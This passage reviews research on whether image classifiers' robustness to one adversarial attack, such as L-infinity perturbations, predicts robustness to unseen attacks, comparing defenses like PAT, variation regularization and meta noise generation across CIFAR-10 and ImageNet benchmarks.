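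Li and colleagues also tried accuracy under the seen attack on the changed images, such as foggy or noisy ones, as a predictor. They describe it as consistently better for attacks that aren't bounded by an Lp norm. That slightly overstates the result, since R-squared rises in nine of the twelve comparisons, stays level in one and falls in two. The largest gain is for StAdv on ImageNet, from 0.52 to 0.66, but for StAdv on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, R-squared only rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Testing the seen attack on changed images therefore can't replace testing a new attack.

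### What the slope means, and where the line ends

From the effective-robustness values that Li and colleagues publish for single models, one can work out the line for the mean of the six attacks. For CIFAR-10 L-infinity models it is approximately

predicted threat-shift score = 4.8 + 0.468 × seen accuracy

A model that scores ten points higher on the seen attack thus tends to score 4.7 points higher on the average unseen one. A low slope shrinks the gaps between models, so a smaller deviation from the line is enough to swap two models in the ranking. If every model lay exactly on the line, the ranking would stay the same.

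Two CIFAR-10 models with similar accuracy on the seen attack swap order on unseen attacks. A convolutional network (WideResNet-34-10) scores 52.4% on the seen attack, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, scores 51.6%. The line predicts that the convolutional network will lead by 0.4 points on unseen attacks, but it trails by 4.1, scoring 26.5% against the transformer's 30.6%.

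Li and colleagues also extended the lines to a seen accuracy of 100% to estimate the highest threat-shift score that existing training methods could reach. The estimates are 52% for CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, 35% for CIFAR-10 L2 models and 52% for ImageNet models. On this estimate, a defense that no L-infinity attack of size 8/255 could fool would still fail on about half of the images under the average unseen attack.

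The 52% figure deserves some caution because it relies on extending the line almost 30 points beyond the best model's score of 70.7% on the seen attack. For ReColor, the line predicts an impossible accuracy of about 117%, and capping that at 100% lowers the average by roughly three points. The average is also far from the prediction for any single attack. The individual lines predict that a perfect L-infinity defense would score at least 79% against the norm attacks and ReColor, but only 2% to 18% against the other three.

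Li and colleagues present the ceiling only as a forecast for current techniques and their variants, not as a limit on what any defense can do. Two models in their tables already score above 46%, even though their accuracy on the seen attack is well short of perfect.

### Adversarial effective robustness

To find models that do better than the trend, Li and colleagues adapted a measure that earlier researchers had used for clean accuracy. Adversarial effective robustness is the vertical distance between a model and the fitted line:

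effective robustness = actual unseen accuracy − unseen accuracy predicted from the seen score

For example, one of the models above 46% uses hypersphere embedding (HE), which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020. HE scales the network's final features and weights to a fixed length during adversarial training. The model scores 53.8% on the seen attack, so the line predicts 4.8 + 0.468 × 53.8 = 30.0% on the unseen ones. It scores 46.2% on them, which gives an effective robustness of 16.2 points.

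Effective robustness shows whether a model's gain on unseen attacks could have been predicted from its accuracy on the seen attack, which a leaderboard of unseen attacks does not show. A large network trained by Gowal and colleagues scored 57.2% on the seen attack and 29.4% on the unseen ones. Adding synthetic training images raised these scores to 66.2% and 33.7%, but effective robustness barely changed, from −2.18 to −2.13. The extra data moved the model up along the line, so the gain on unseen attacks was predictable from the gain on the seen one. HE's advantage over its neighbours could not have been predicted from accuracy on the seen attack.

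Li and colleagues point out that a model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily good, because its accuracy on the seen attack may be low. Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the line. Eight of the ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest seen accuracy fall 1 to 2.5 points below the line. If it were fitted only to models like these, it would be lower at the high-accuracy end, and most of them would have effective robustness near zero.

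### Which defenses moved in the CIFAR-10 ranking

Li and colleagues print 20 rows of their ranking of CIFAR-10 L-infinity models. Each row gives a model's rank by seen accuracy and by an overall shifted score, which is the mean of the changed-image score and the threat-shift score. Six of the rows follow.

| Defense | Seen accuracy | Changed images | Unseen attacks | Overall | Place, seen | Place, overall |
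|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, largest model | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 40.1% | 1 | 2 |
| AS | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 2 | 1 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 32.6% | 22 | 57 |
| AWP | 60.1% | 38.2% | 31.3% | 34.8% | 26 | 27 |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 39.3% | 70 | 3 |
| FAT | 53.6% | 32.9% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 71 | 59 |

HE rises the most, from 70th to 3rd. FAT, another variant of adversarial training, starts one place below it and does slightly better on changed images, so HE's entire rise comes from the unseen attacks. If HE's accuracy on those attacks had been the 30.0% that the line predicts, its overall score would have been 31.2%, lower than FAT's.

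We can narrow down where HE's points come from without seeing its individual scores. HE averages 46.2% over six attacks, so its six accuracies add up to 277. Its accuracy can be at most 53.8% under the L-infinity attack with the larger budget, which is its accuracy on the seen attack, and at most 85.1% under L2 and ReColor, which is its clean accuracy. The other three attacks, PPGD, LPA and StAdv, must therefore contribute at least 53 points together, while the fitted lines predict a total of 15. This puts HE far above the trend on at least one of these three attacks, which break most other defenses. Such an unusual score can also mean that an attack didn't work properly, which needs to be examined separately.

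The new leader, adaptive smoothing (AS), by Bai and colleagues (2023), combines two networks. It moves up only one place, but the number of places a defense moves can be a poor measure of how much the move matters. AS trails BDM, a method that trains on images from a diffusion model, by 1.2 points on the seen attack and 1.1 on changed images, but leads it by 10.9 on unseen attacks. Someone who picked the top model by L-infinity accuracy would choose BDM and lose those 10.9 points, nearly a quarter of AS's accuracy on unseen attacks.

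HAT, a method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), falls from 22nd to 57th, and a reader could easily take this for a defense that fails against new attacks. Most of the fall has another cause. When Li and colleagues added noise to the images and then ran the ordinary L-infinity attack, HAT's accuracy dropped far more than that of other models:

| Type of noise | HAT's drop in accuracy | Average drop |
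|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 43 points | 12 points |
| Gaussian | 46 points | 9 points |
| Shot | 38 points | 8 points |

HAT's excess over the average for the three kinds of noise adds up to 98 points. Each corruption counts for one-fifteenth of the corruption score, which is half of the changed-image score, which is half of the overall score. The excess therefore lowered HAT's overall score by 98/60, or about 1.6 points. With an average response to noise, HAT would have scored 34.2% and placed between 28th and 35th, so noise accounts for well over half of the drop.

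HAT is also slightly weak against the new attacks. It trails AWP, a similarly strong model, by 1.1 points against them and by 3.1 points on changed images. The sensitivity to noise does not seem to come from the training method itself, because Li and colleagues found no such drop in the three other HAT-trained models on RobustBench.

### Rank correlation in the printed rows

Since the overall ranking mixes changed images with changed attacks, it's better to compare the seen score directly with the threat-shift score. Over the 20 printed rows, the squared differences in place add up to 360.5, with tied models sharing the average of their places, so

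ρ = 1 − (6 × 360.5)/(20 × 399) ≈ 0.73

HE alone contributes 196 to that sum because it ranks 16th of the 20 on the seen attack and 2nd on the unseen ones. Without HE, rho rises to about 0.88. R-squared for the 20 rows is only 0.25, compared with 0.84 for all CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, because HE and AS both lie far from any line through the others.

These numbers should not be generalized to all defenses, because the 20 rows are a selection from a much longer ranking. Li and colleagues also marked large differences in rank in the table, and a selection that includes striking cases will make the two scores look less related than they are. The choice of attacks makes them look more related, because two of the six are norm attacks, which the seen score predicts well. A threat-shift score based only on PPGD, LPA and StAdv would probably agree much less with the L-infinity ranking.

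The first ten rows do form a complete set, because they are the ten best models on the seen attack. Among them, rho between the seen score and the threat-shift score is about 0.40. On the threat-shift score, the tenth model, DyART, moves up to second, behind AS, while the models in fifth and sixth place tie for eighth. Near the top, the L-infinity order therefore predicts the threat-shift order rather weakly.

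### How the choice of models changes the answer

The 706 models include both published models and Li and colleagues' own, and the fit depends on the proportion of each. Their own models are usually weaker and were trained in more similar ways. To test the effect of the mix, the team removed models whose combined clean and robust accuracy fell below a threshold, which they raised step by step. They also ran the regressions on published models alone.

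For CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, R-squared is lower over published models than over all models under two of the unseen attacks, ReColor and L2, as it is for fog, noise and contrast. The difference can be large, as with Gaussian noise, where R-squared was 0.86 over all models and 0.35 over published ones. Li and colleagues link the difference to the more varied training methods of the published models. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the fitted lines, because people choose from the published models.

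Among CIFAR-10 L2 models, by contrast, removing the weaker models improves most correlations with unseen attacks. The published and home-made models follow two different lines, most visibly under PPGD. A single line through both sets fits neither very well, so removing models from either set improves the fit. The R-squared of 0.51 for PPGD is therefore partly a result of pooling the two sets.

All of these models have some robustness to their seen attack. Kaufmann and colleagues, in the 2023 version of their ImageNet study, also tested models without any adversarial training, and this changes the picture. Accuracy under norm attacks and UA2, the mean accuracy over their eight unseen attacks, correlate among adversarially trained models but not across all the models they tested. Ten of their models show why:

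| Model | Adversarial training | L-infinity accuracy (4/255) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-50 + CutMix | none | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 0.0% | 19.2% |
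| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | none | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Swin-base | none | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Among the four adversarially trained models, the correlation between accuracy on the seen attack and UA2 is high (Pearson's r = 0.90) because the two newer architectures beat the two ResNets on both scores. But within each of those pairs, the model with the higher accuracy on the seen attack has the lower UA2. Over all ten models, r is 0.44 and rho is about 0.35. Three large models that an L-infinity attack breaks completely have a higher UA2 than either of the adversarially trained ResNets. DINOv2, which learned general image features from a very large unlabelled collection, has the highest UA2 of all.

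These ten are again a selection, mostly of models with an unusually good combination of scores, so the coefficients are only illustrative. But the individual cases show that a model can do fairly well on this suite with no L-infinity robustness at all. For such models, a seen score of 0% is of very little use in predicting unseen accuracy, whereas a 20-point difference in seen scores among adversarially trained models is quite informative.

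UA2 also combines attacks that favour different models. Under the JPEG attack, ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 0.0% and the ViT-base with L-infinity training scores 52.6%. Under Kaleidoscope, ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 16.1% and the ViT-base 8.1%. The same L-infinity score can therefore be a good predictor for some attacks in a suite and misleading for others.

### A related result for intrusion detectors

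*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) addresses a similar question about programs that detect attacks in network traffic. The researchers trained four kinds of detector on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a collection of recorded traffic with six families of attack. They measured how many malicious connections each detector still caught after small adversarial changes to the data. Then they left one family out of training at a time and measured how much of that family each detector caught.

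Every detector did much worse on the unseen families than under the worst adversarial changes. The gap was 23.5 percentage points for a random forest, 59.5 for XGBoost (another method based on decision trees), 65.0 for a convolutional network and 71.8 for a transformer. Each detector did worse on the unseen families in all five of its training runs. The researchers conclude that robustness overstates how well a detector catches unseen families and ranks detectors only coarsely.

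The analogy with images is loose because an unseen family here is a new kind of malicious activity, such as a botnet, whereas StAdv and LPA are new ways of disguising an image whose content stays the same. With only four detectors, a rank correlation would also be very uncertain. The size of the gaps is still informative, because in the first test both neural networks caught at least 99.8% of the malicious connections under a white-box PGD attack with a small budget.

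## Which defenses lose their places, and which gain them?

When evaluators add new attack types, defenses trained against L-infinity attacks usually fall in the rankings, while those trained against L2 or perceptual attacks usually rise. Some large models with no adversarial training also rise. These findings come from studies from 2020 to 2024. Several compare defenses that also differ in their training data, which can matter as much as the training method.

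### A RobustBench leader against 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defenses against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types are L1, L2, L-infinity, ReColor, StAdv, Elastic, two versions of JPEG, and a perceptual attack that succeeds if either PPGD or LPA does. Each defense therefore has 181 accuracy scores, including one on clean images.

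The benchmark combines a defense's accuracies against different attacks using the competitiveness ratio. For each attack, Dai and colleagues trained a small network (ResNet-18) directly against that attack three times and averaged the resulting accuracies. A defense's ratio is its accuracy against the attack as a percentage of that average. The four attacks below are an invented example.

| Attack | Defense | Reference | Ratio |
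|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, weak | 72% | 80% | 90 |
| L-infinity, strong | 30% | 40% | 75 |
| Warping, weak | 35% | 70% | 50 |
| Warping, strong | 5% | 20% | 25 |

The defense's score is the mean of the four ratios, 60. The UAR measure from the 2019 ImageNet study adds up the accuracies within each attack type before dividing, which gives 85 for L-infinity and 44 for warping, an average of about 65. The competitiveness ratio is lower because strong attacks, where this defense does worst, count as much as weak ones. When Dai and colleagues divided average accuracies instead, scores rose but the top three stayed the same. A large network or a better training method can beat the reference and score above 100 on some attacks.

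One of the 16 defenses uses a method by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), which adds synthetic images to adversarial training. Dai and colleagues describe it as the top approach on RobustBench at the time. They tested an L-infinity and an L2 version, both on WideResNet-28-10.

| Place | Defense | Attacks used in training | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meta noise generation, extra images | L1, L2, L-infinity | 67.76 |
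| 2 | Rebuffi, L2 version | L2 | 65.44 |
| 3 | Meta noise generation | L1, L2, L-infinity | 63.54 |
| 4 and 5 | Perceptual training with variation regularization; manifold regularization | perceptual; none | below 63.54 |
| 6 | Perceptual training | perceptual | below 63.54 |
| 7 | Rebuffi, L-infinity version | L-infinity | below 63.54 |

According to Li and colleagues, the L-infinity version classifies about 61% of images correctly under its seen attack. That is probably the best L-infinity score of the 16, but the model ranks only seventh on the average ratio, at least 1.9 points behind the L2 version. The L2 version leads even though its training budget covers less of the test, with four of the 20 L2 strengths compared with six of the 20 L-infinity strengths for the L-infinity version.

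A second benchmark, OODRobustBench, doesn't clearly confirm the gap. What appear to be the same two models score nearly the same on average across its six unseen attacks, 33.6% for the L-infinity version and 33.3% for the L2 version. But the benchmark uses different budgets for L-infinity and L2 models on two of the six attacks, so these averages aren't strictly comparable.

The L-infinity version ranks seventh even though it has the highest ratio of all 16 defenses on Elastic, 38.48. Every defense does badly on that attack, so the lead adds little to its average.

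Manifold regularization, by Jin and Rinard (2020), ranked above the L-infinity version without using adversarial examples. It adds two penalties to ordinary training. One discourages the network's pattern of active units from changing when random noise is added to the image, and the other limits how fast the output can change with the input. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, it scored 36.8% under an L-infinity attack and 28.4% under StAdv, compared with 49.0% and 4.8% for an ordinary L-infinity model.

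Extra training data explains part of the order at the top of the leaderboard. The first and third defenses use the same method and architecture, but the first was also trained on additional images and scores 4.2 points higher. Without those images, meta noise generation ranks below the L2 version, which was trained on additional data. Dai and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with perceptual training and a million synthetic images. It scored 69.14, higher than every defense on the leaderboard, but that score may be somewhat too high because they used weaker norm attacks in that experiment.

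### L2 training against L-infinity training

The 2023 version of the ImageNet study by Kaufmann and colleagues compares the two kinds of norm training more directly. Each of its attacks has a set of hidden settings, such as the inputs to the sine waves that draw Wood's rings, and a formula that turns an image and these settings into an altered image. PGD then searches for settings that make the model fail, within a budget on the settings.

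Kaufmann and colleagues built 19 such attacks. Eight form the core suite, and the other eleven are for tuning defenses and for fuller tests. Defenses may not train on the test attacks. Every attack has three strengths, and UA2 normally refers to the medium one. People can still recognize the images at that strength. Human raters chose the right label for 91.2% of attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. They did worst on images attacked with Glitch, labeling 80.2% correctly.

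A ResNet-50 with L-infinity training beats one with L2 training under an L-infinity attack (38.9% to 34.1%) but loses on UA2. The table gives UA2 for several training budgets:

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| L2 | 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L2 | 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| L2 | 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| L-infinity | 2/255 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9% |
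| L-infinity | 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |

Clean accuracy is a rough way to match models trained with budgets in different norms. L2 training leads L-infinity training by 4.3 points at about 63% clean accuracy and by 3.9 points at about 55%, but the two do equally well with the smallest budgets. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, although its lead at the largest budgets comes entirely from the JPEG attack, on which the L2 model scores 39.7% and the L-infinity model 6.9%.

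The gap was similar on CIFAR-10, where L2 training reached a UA2 of 45.8% and L-infinity training 41.5%. It disappeared for models trained on 50 million generated images, which scored 51.2% with L2 training and 51.5% with L-infinity training. These models were also trained with half the perturbation budget (0.5 instead of 1 for L2, and 4/255 instead of 8/255 for L-infinity), so the larger dataset may not be the only reason the gap disappeared.

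A smaller budget alone probably wouldn't have helped the L-infinity model. In another comparison on CIFAR-10, halving its budget lowered UA2 from 41.4% to 37.3%. The generated images therefore seem to have added more than the ten points the L-infinity model gained. If so, L2 training may mostly help models that have little data.

Adversarial training's advantage depends on the attacker optimizing the attack. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with random settings, which makes them resemble bad weather or a faulty camera. With these settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2%, ahead of the L2 model at 43.2% and the L-infinity model at 40.6%. When the researchers used PGD to optimize the settings, the ordinary model fell from first to last.

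### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues built perceptual adversarial training (PAT) on their LPIPS attacks. It works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attack may use any image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original. The full LPA attack would be too slow to run at every training step, so PAT uses a faster version that skips the search for the best penalty weight. This version also doesn't pull the final image back within the chosen distance, so some training images exceed it.

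PAT has two versions, which differ in the network they use to measure LPIPS distances. One uses the classifier being trained, so the distance changes during training. The other uses a separate AlexNet, an older image classifier whose distances tracked human judgments best in the PAT paper's study.

On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues tested both versions against five attacks: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColor. They used their human study to set each attack's budget so that people notice the five kinds of change about equally often. Union accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all five attacks.

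| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity attack | Place | Union of five | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 1 | 0.5% | 4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 2 | 25.5% | 2 |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 3 | 12.3% | 3 |
| PAT, own network | 72.6% | 45.0% | 4 | 32.5% | 1 |

Five of the six pairs of models reverse order. The last three models are within two points of each other on the L-infinity attack, which is within the margin of error for 5,000 test images, so their order there means little. The L-infinity model's fall from first to last is well beyond chance. It has only 3.7% accuracy under the L2 attack and 4.6% under StAdv, and either result alone would keep its union accuracy below 5%.

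PAT leads L2 training by about 20 points in the union column, but by only about 7 points when averaged over the five attacks. Under the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks, the L2 model does slightly better than PAT with its own network. PAT does better on StAdv, by 51.3% to 22.8%, and on ReColor, by 45.1% to 31.2%.

The lead almost vanishes on attacks that PAT's designers did not choose. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight core attacks on ImageNet-100 models and got the following scores:

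| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with variation regularization | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT beats L2 training by 1.2 points, too small a gap to be a clear win with 5,000 images. (The paper's main text gives 22.6% for the best norm-trained model, which makes the gap look larger.) PAT still beats L-infinity training easily and has better clean accuracy than the L2 model. Adding a second method (last row) raises UA2 by another 3.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

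### Penalizing changes in the output

That second method comes from Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Variation regularization adds a penalty to adversarial training. For each image, the training algorithm looks for the two permitted versions on which the network's outputs differ most, and it penalizes the distance between those outputs. For one image x with label y, the quantity to minimize is

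max over x′ in S of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ × max over x′, x″ in S of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

Here S is the set of changes allowed by the seen attack, ℓ is the loss, f is the classifier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, h is the network's final class scores. PGD finds x′ and x″ by moving two copies of the image at the same time. The method uses nothing from outside S, and its stated justification is a bound on how much worse a model can do under a larger threat model.

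Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models against L-infinity attacks of up to 8/255, with and without the penalty. In the table below, "seen or StAdv" means that the attacker succeeds if either attack works. The last column also includes an L-infinity attack with a larger budget, an L2 attack and ReColor.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Seen attack | Seen or StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
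| ResNet-18, no penalty | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, λ = 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, no penalty | 85.9% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, λ = 0.7 | 72.7% | 49.9% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

Unlike PAT, this method usually makes its gains without losing accuracy on the seen attack. Over eight such comparisons on three datasets, seen accuracy rose in seven and fell in one. Clean accuracy fell in all eight, by 13 points for the WideResNet. The larger network without the penalty leads the smaller one with it by one point on the seen attack, but trails it by 1.1% to 12.6% when the attacker may use any of the attacks.

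### Mixing norms and augmenting images

Meta noise generation, by Madaan and colleagues (2020), takes first and third place in MultiRobustBench. It trains against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, picking one at random for each image. A second network learns to generate noise for the training images, and a penalty pushes the classifier to make similar predictions on the clean, attacked and noisy versions of each image.

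In the CIFAR-10 tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, meta noise generation reached a UA2 of 51.1%, 11.3 points above the best norm-trained model in the same table (39.8%). The paper's main text reports a larger gain because it uses a weaker L2 model, which scored 21.4%, as the baseline.

Some of the 11.3 points may come from extra training data. The tested model's clean accuracy of 88.9% matches the 88.87% that MultiRobustBench lists for the version trained with extra images, while the version trained without them has 81.45%. The L-infinity model trained on 50 million generated images scored 51.5%, so plain norm training does as well on this suite when it has enough data.

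PixMix is a form of data augmentation, which means that it alters training images without searching for the change that does the most damage. On its own it helps little against optimized attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with TRADES training against L-infinity attacks:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix only | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
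| L-infinity, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

PixMix raises both UA2 and clean accuracy at both budgets, which is unusual among these methods. A model trained with PixMix at 4/255 beats plain training at 8/255 by 3.7 points on UA2 and 7.1 points on clean images. The comparison omits accuracy under the L-infinity attack, so we can't tell whether these models would also change places on an L-infinity leaderboard.

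### Seen and unseen scores side by side

Li and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 defenses of different kinds with OODRobustBench. The table below compares each defense's accuracy under an L-infinity attack of 8/255 with its average accuracy under PPGD, LPA, StAdv and ReColor. It shows ten of the defenses, with their places among all 16.

| Defense | L-infinity attack | Place | Four other attacks | Place |
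|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L-infinity training | 49.4% | tied 1 | 19.1% | 8 |
| Variation regularization | 48.9% | 3 | 24.8% | 6 |
| MSD + REx | 43.3% | 4 | 19.0% | 9 |
| Composite-attack training (GAT-fs) | 41.9% | 5 | 17.2% | 10 |
| Four attacks, average loss | 39.9% | 6 | 25.0% | 5 |
| PAT, own network | 30.4% | 8 | 32.1% | 3 |
| PAT with variation regularization | 29.4% | 9 | 55.0% | 1 |
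| PAT, AlexNet | 28.6% | 10 | 48.4% | 2 |
| Four attacks, maximum loss | 25.6% | 11 | 30.2% | 4 |
| CARD-Deck | 1.0% | 14 | 0.0% | tied 15 |

The three PAT models rise from eighth, ninth and tenth place into the top three, while ordinary L-infinity training drops from a tie for first to eighth. PAT with variation regularization loses 20 points on the L-infinity attack and gains almost 36 on the others.

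Some defenses designed for breadth do not gain places. GAT-fs trains against attacks that combine several changes, such as a colour shift and a norm-bounded change, but it does worse than ordinary L-infinity training in both columns. MSD + REx also does worse in both. MSD computes a step for each of several norms and takes the most damaging one, and REx treats the attacks as if they were different datasets. CARD-Deck leads RobustBench's separate table for common corruptions but has almost no accuracy against any optimized attack.

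The average in the second column favours PAT because two of the four attacks it averages, PPGD and LPA, use the same perceptual distance as PAT's training and so are not fully unseen for PAT. Scores are published for each attack, so these two can be separated from the other two. The first three rows come from Laidlaw and colleagues, and the last from Dai and colleagues in 2022.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | StAdv | ReColor | Mean | PPGD | LPA | Mean |
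|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4.8% | 54.5% | 29.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| PAT, own network | 46.4% | 71.0% | 58.7% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 64.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 26.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| PAT, AlexNet, with variation regularization | 61.8% | 70.7% | 66.3% | 56.9% | 30.8% | 43.9% |

PAT still ranks above L-infinity training when attacks used in training are separated from unseen ones. Its average accuracy on StAdv and ReColor, neither of which was used to train it, is about twice that of the L-infinity model. The AlexNet version of PAT also beats models trained directly against those attacks, for which Laidlaw and colleagues measured accuracies of 53.9% on StAdv and 65.0% on ReColor.

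The further gain from variation regularization nearly disappears on StAdv and ReColor, where the penalty changes PAT's average by only 0.3 points. Nearly all of the improvement comes from PPGD and LPA, which had a budget of 0.5 in the test, while the model had trained with a budget of 1.

With a smaller training budget, the penalty does help on the other two attacks. For PAT models trained at 0.5, Dai and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 5.8% to 44.9% on StAdv and from 60.8% to 80.5% on ReColor, but lowered it from 38.8% to 31.4% under the L-infinity attack. The penalty seems to matter most when the model was trained on a fairly small set of changes.

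The same problem affects the two defenses in the table that were trained against four attacks, because those four included StAdv and ReColor. Only PPGD and LPA were unseen for them, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured 8.6% and 1.1% on those attacks for the maximum-loss version. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of these defenses had been trained on the test attacks, and that this makes a fair comparison difficult.

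### Large models without adversarial training

Several of the models with the highest UA2 scores on ImageNet were not trained to resist attacks, including DINOv2 and the large version of ConvNeXt-V2, a recent convolutional network. The usual L-infinity attack breaks ConvNeXt-V2 completely, and a stronger one completely breaks DINOv2, so an L-infinity leaderboard would rank both below any serious defense.

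Newer training methods account for some of this. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from the first ConvNeXt in a new normalization layer and in self-supervised pretraining, in which the network first learns from images without labels. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two generations at equal size:

| Parameters | ConvNeXt-V1, UA2 | ConvNeXt-V2, UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| about 28 million | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 9.7% | 14.9% |
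| 198 million | 10.6% | 19.1% |

The newer generation does better at every size, and larger models do better within each generation. Clean accuracy rises by only one to two points between generations, so better classification alone doesn't explain the gain. Data augmentation also helps, though less. CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another, raises an ordinary ResNet-50 from about 1% to 6%.

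These models gain places on particular attacks. The table compares ConvNeXt-V2-large with a ConvNeXt-base that had L-infinity training.

| Attack | ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Snow | 4.0% | 30.2% |
| Wood | 34.4% | 47.9% |
| Elastic | 39.1% | 23.8% |
| Gabor | 23.1% | 12.8% |
| Kaleidoscope | 16.1% | 2.5% |
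| Glitch | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| Pixel | 15.5% | 9.7% |

The model without adversarial training does better on five of the eight attacks, but its average is lower (19.2% against 22.3%) because it does much worse on JPEG and Snow. It is also larger and was trained on more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. It would be a poor choice against an attacker who can alter pixels or JPEG frequencies freely, but the adversarially trained model is weaker against warping and coloured polygons.

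### Where the old order holds

The leading defenses sometimes stay at or near the top. Among the ten ImageNet models with the highest seen accuracy in OODRobustBench, all with L-infinity training, the rank correlation between seen accuracy and the average over six unseen attacks is 0.85. The correlation is 0.81 for the top ten CIFAR-10 models with L2 training, but only about 0.40 for the top ten CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity training. The top two models keep their places in the L2 list and swap places in the ImageNet list.

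Most of the ImageNet entries come from two research groups and differ mainly in architecture and size, while the top ten CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity training use more varied methods, such as AS and DyART.

A method with a large gain under one norm may not repeat it under another. MMA, by Ding and colleagues (2020), is designed to maximize the distance from each image to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues found that its L-infinity version scored 35.1% on the six unseen attacks, compared with 21.8% for an ordinary model with similar accuracy on the seen attack. Its L2 version ranked last among the 19 L2 models they list, on both the seen and unseen attacks.

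Vision transformers make the clearest gains in the ImageNet list. One with a convolutional first stage (ViT-B-ConvStem) moves from 7th on the seen attack to 3rd on the unseen ones, and a plain ViT-B from the same group moves from 14th to 9th. In a comparison of four architectures trained with the same recipe, only the ViT-B did better on unseen attacks than predicted from its seen accuracy, and the difference was one point. It still ranked below the ConvNeXt-B, which led it by ten points on the seen attack and four on the unseen ones.

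## Why does training against one kind of perturbation leave others open?

Adversarial training lowers a model's loss on the images that the training attack can produce, but doesn't directly lower it on others. How well the model does under an unseen attack depends on how much the images that attack can produce overlap with those from the training attack, and on whether the features the model relies on remain reliable under the new attack. Researchers have proved parts of this explanation for simplified data and measured other parts in real networks, but the link between the proofs and the measurements is still mostly conjecture.

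### What fits inside a norm ball

The images within a budget form a ball around the original. For the L-infinity norm, this ball is a cube whose corners are the images with every value changed by the full budget. On CIFAR-10, neither the cube for 8/255 nor the L2 ball for 0.5 contains the other. Nearly all of the cube is outside the L2 ball, because a point picked at random inside the cube lies about 1.0 from the centre, twice the L2 budget.

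The two balls overlap on changes that are small and spread over many values. An attacker who spreads the L2 budget evenly changes each value by only 2.3/255. An attacker who changes values by the full 8/255 that the L∞ ball allows can change 254 of them, about one in twelve, before the L2 budget runs out.

The mismatch between norms grows with image size and affects accuracy. In 2022, Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models with the same budgets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, which has ten ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels. A corner of the L-infinity ball of radius 12/255 lies 5 times the L2 training budget from the original image on CIFAR-10 and 37 times on ImageNette. When the attacker could also use that L-infinity attack, the L2-trained model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.0% to 0.0% on ImageNette. Adding an L2 attack of length 1 cut the L-infinity-trained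 model's accuracy from 47.5% to 24.9% on CIFAR-10 but did not reduce it on ImageNette, where a change of that length is tiny compared with the L-infinity ball. How well robustness transfers between norms therefore depends partly on the budgets the evaluator picks.

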